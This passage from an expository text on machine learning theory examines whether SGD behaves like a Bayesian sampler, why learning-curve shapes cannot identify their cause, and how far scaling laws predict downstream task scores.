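The theorem applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, but engineers find functions by gradient descent. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares these two ways of choosing a function. The paper defines a function by its labels on a fixed set of test examples, so with two classes and 100 test images there are 2^100 functions, or about 10^30.

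For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different starting weights, stopping each as soon as it fitted the training set, and counted how often training produced each function. They then estimated how likely each function would be if they instead drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training set. The tasks included handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and film reviews.

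The two probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and optimisers. Among functions that fitted the training set, the probability under random drawing varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most likely functions had low test error. A small number of functions can therefore have most of the total probability. For example, if 1,000 low-error functions each have a probability of 10^(−6) and 10^30 high-error functions each have a probability of 10^(−40), drawing a low-error function is ten million times more likely than drawing a high-error one.

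Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise well mainly because their design makes some functions far more likely than others, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect. But they used two-class tasks, and their estimates for randomly drawn networks assumed infinite width.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by drawing random weights for ordinary small networks until they had 2,000 networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. These networks had an average test error of 17.2%, compared with 3.7% for networks trained with SGD from standard starting weights.

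Chiang and co-workers had earlier found little difference in test error between random drawing and SGD. Peleg and Hein traced this to starting weights that were too large. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss is tiny once the network fits the training examples, and training almost stops. With those starting weights, SGD's test error was 16.4%, close to the result for random drawing.

Making the networks wider improved those trained with SGD but barely changed the random ones, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Making them deeper raised the error of both. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that drawing networks at random works worse as width increases but better as depth increases, so the effect of depth seems to depend on the setting.

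The training sets in these experiments had to be small, because the chance that a random network fits the data, P(S), shrinks with every example. For 32 examples with two classes, guessing every label by coin flip would succeed about once in 4 billion attempts. In 2026, Yang and co-workers used simulation methods from molecular dynamics and larger training sets, and reported that random drawing often did about as well as careful training.

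Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that n explains the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, which made the number of possible networks finite, and estimated how many had each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time and avoids accuracy combinations it has already visited often. The more strongly it has to avoid a combination, the more networks have that combination.

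The comparison covered three architectures, using 30, 300 and 600 training images of handwritten digits and clothes. SGD's advantage over drawing networks at random generally shrank as the number of training images grew. Training therefore seems to matter most when data is scarce, while the network's design matters more as the training set grows. But 600 images is a very small training set, and networks in ordinary use, unlike those tested, have weights that can take any value.

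Mingard and colleagues found that the likely functions are simple as well as accurate, and many researchers treat this as an instance of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to this kind of explanation for a different reason. The classical theorems link low test error to a small collection of possible functions, but no theorem shows that an individual function is more likely to be right because it is simple.

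A family of curves can have a short formula and still be very flexible. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but changing it can split arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen points into two groups in any way.

The bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis partly avoids this problem because it isn't stated in terms of simplicity. It holds for any assignment of probabilities to functions, and it is low only if the functions that fit the data are likely. Whether they are likely for photographs or text depends on the data, and the theorem does not explain it. If the true labels followed a rule that random networks almost never produce, the same network would have a high, slowly falling learning curve.

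### What the shape of a curve cannot settle

Novikov argues that we cannot use the shape of a learning curve to work out the details of any match between network and data, because different mechanisms produce the same curve.

Averaging exponential learning curves can produce a power law. Suppose each learner's error after n examples is e^(−λn), where the rate λ differs between learners. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 1/2 and scale 1, in which higher rates are steadily rarer, the average error is exactly 1/√(1 + n). For large n, this is a power law with β = 0.5, although no individual learner follows one. The average error is about 10% after 100 examples and 1% after 10,000.

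Hutter's memorising learner has errors of 8.9% and 0.89% at the same points when item i appears with probability 1/(i·(i+1)), and all of this error comes from rare items. A measured curve of this shape could have either cause. Novikov adds a third possible cause, a power-law spectrum of fast and slow directions in the training process. He concludes that it is a mistake to infer a learning system's internal mechanism from its learning curve.

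The same paper claims that the curve's shape mainly reflects the environment, meaning how often the learner meets each situation. But if differences between learners can produce the same curve as rare situations, we cannot infer the environment from the curve either. Novikov also acknowledges that his model leaves out generalisation, because the learner either masters a situation or does not, and mastering one does not help with another.

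His argument applies to the exponent as well as to the general shape. Four of the explanations for power laws described earlier can all give β = 1/3:

| Explanation | What would give β = 1/3 | A check that does not use the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest example | Inputs that vary in 12 independent ways (with k = 4) | Estimate the intrinsic dimension from distances between inputs |
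| Eigenvalues of a kernel | The i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−4/3) | Compute the eigenvalues from a sample |
| Rare items | The i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−3/2) | Count the items |
| Concentrated predictions | Any data with a few likely answers and many close calls | Spread the right answers evenly, which should remove the power law |

As the last column shows, Novikov's argument applies only if the curve is all we have. If we use a theory to calculate the exponent from a measurement of the data and then compare it with a new curve, the prediction can be wrong, so a match is evidence for the theory.

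Such tests have given mixed results. The formula 4/d from Bahri and colleagues held for artificial data but not clearly for real images. The slopes that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted for two text collections matched the measured ones, but the two collections' slopes were too similar to show that the text determines the slope.

According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, Bordelon and co-workers made a stronger prediction in 2020. From a sample of MNIST, they estimated the eigenvalues of a wide network's kernel and how much the digit labels depended on each pattern. They used these estimates to calculate the test error of networks trained on smaller samples, and the measured errors were close to the calculated ones. The calculation gives the height of the curve as well as its slope, so many fewer mechanisms could match it by chance. The method needs a sample larger than the training sets it makes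 predictions for, and it applies to squared error and to networks wide enough to behave like a kernel.

Researchers can also separate mechanisms by deliberately changing the data. The experiment with noisy CIFAR-10 pixels pointed to the geometry of the inputs, and the random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues gave evidence against rare items being the only cause. Fitting a formula to a single curve could not have supported either conclusion.

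### Data from other sources

The bounds and exponents above all depend on the assumption that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. The test examples used to measure a learning curve also come from that source, so the curve describes how well a network predicts new examples from it.

Two networks can have the same learning curve but generalise differently to data from another source. Suppose networks are trained to tell cows from camels using photographs from a source where 98% of the cows stand on grass and 98% of the camels stand on sand. A network that looks only at the ground is wrong on 2% of new photographs from this source, and a network that looks at the animals might also be wrong on 2%. Their learning curves could be identical down to 2%. In a collection where half the cows stand on sand and half the camels on grass, the first network would be wrong half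 the time, while the second would still be wrong on about 2%. The rare photographs of cows on sand could eventually teach the first network to look at the animal, but its learning curve would not show whether this had happened.

Language models are a practical case. Developers measure the loss on held-out text, but they care about downstream tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. To predict a large model's score, researchers often fit a formula to small models:

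score = a·e^(c·loss) + b

With c = 1, the score is linear in e^loss. If the score rises from 60% to 64% when the loss falls from 2.5 to 2.3, the formula predicts 67.3% at a loss of 2.1.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and co-workers to check how often such a relationship holds. Scores followed a close linear law in 18 tasks (39%). The other 28 fell into five groups: scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction along the way, were too noisy for a reliable fit, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly. In the last group, the jump was hard to predict from small models.

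The results also depended on which held-out text was used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On the HellaSwag benchmark, both sets of models followed the same line when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, switching the held-out text from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

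The trends also depended on details of the test. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a 2025 study by Magnusson and co-workers, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two studies. Scores on a set of common-sense questions changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the 2025 study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

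The 39% figure applies to single tasks and comes from one collection of models and tasks. Lourie and colleagues think that better measurement might make more tasks predictable. An index that averages many tests can rise steadily even if some of those tests behave irregularly, which is consistent with OpenAI's releases, where models with lower loss had higher scores. These comparisons also plot scores against loss, not n, so even for a task with a close linear law, predicting how more text would affect the score requires a second curve from training data to loss.
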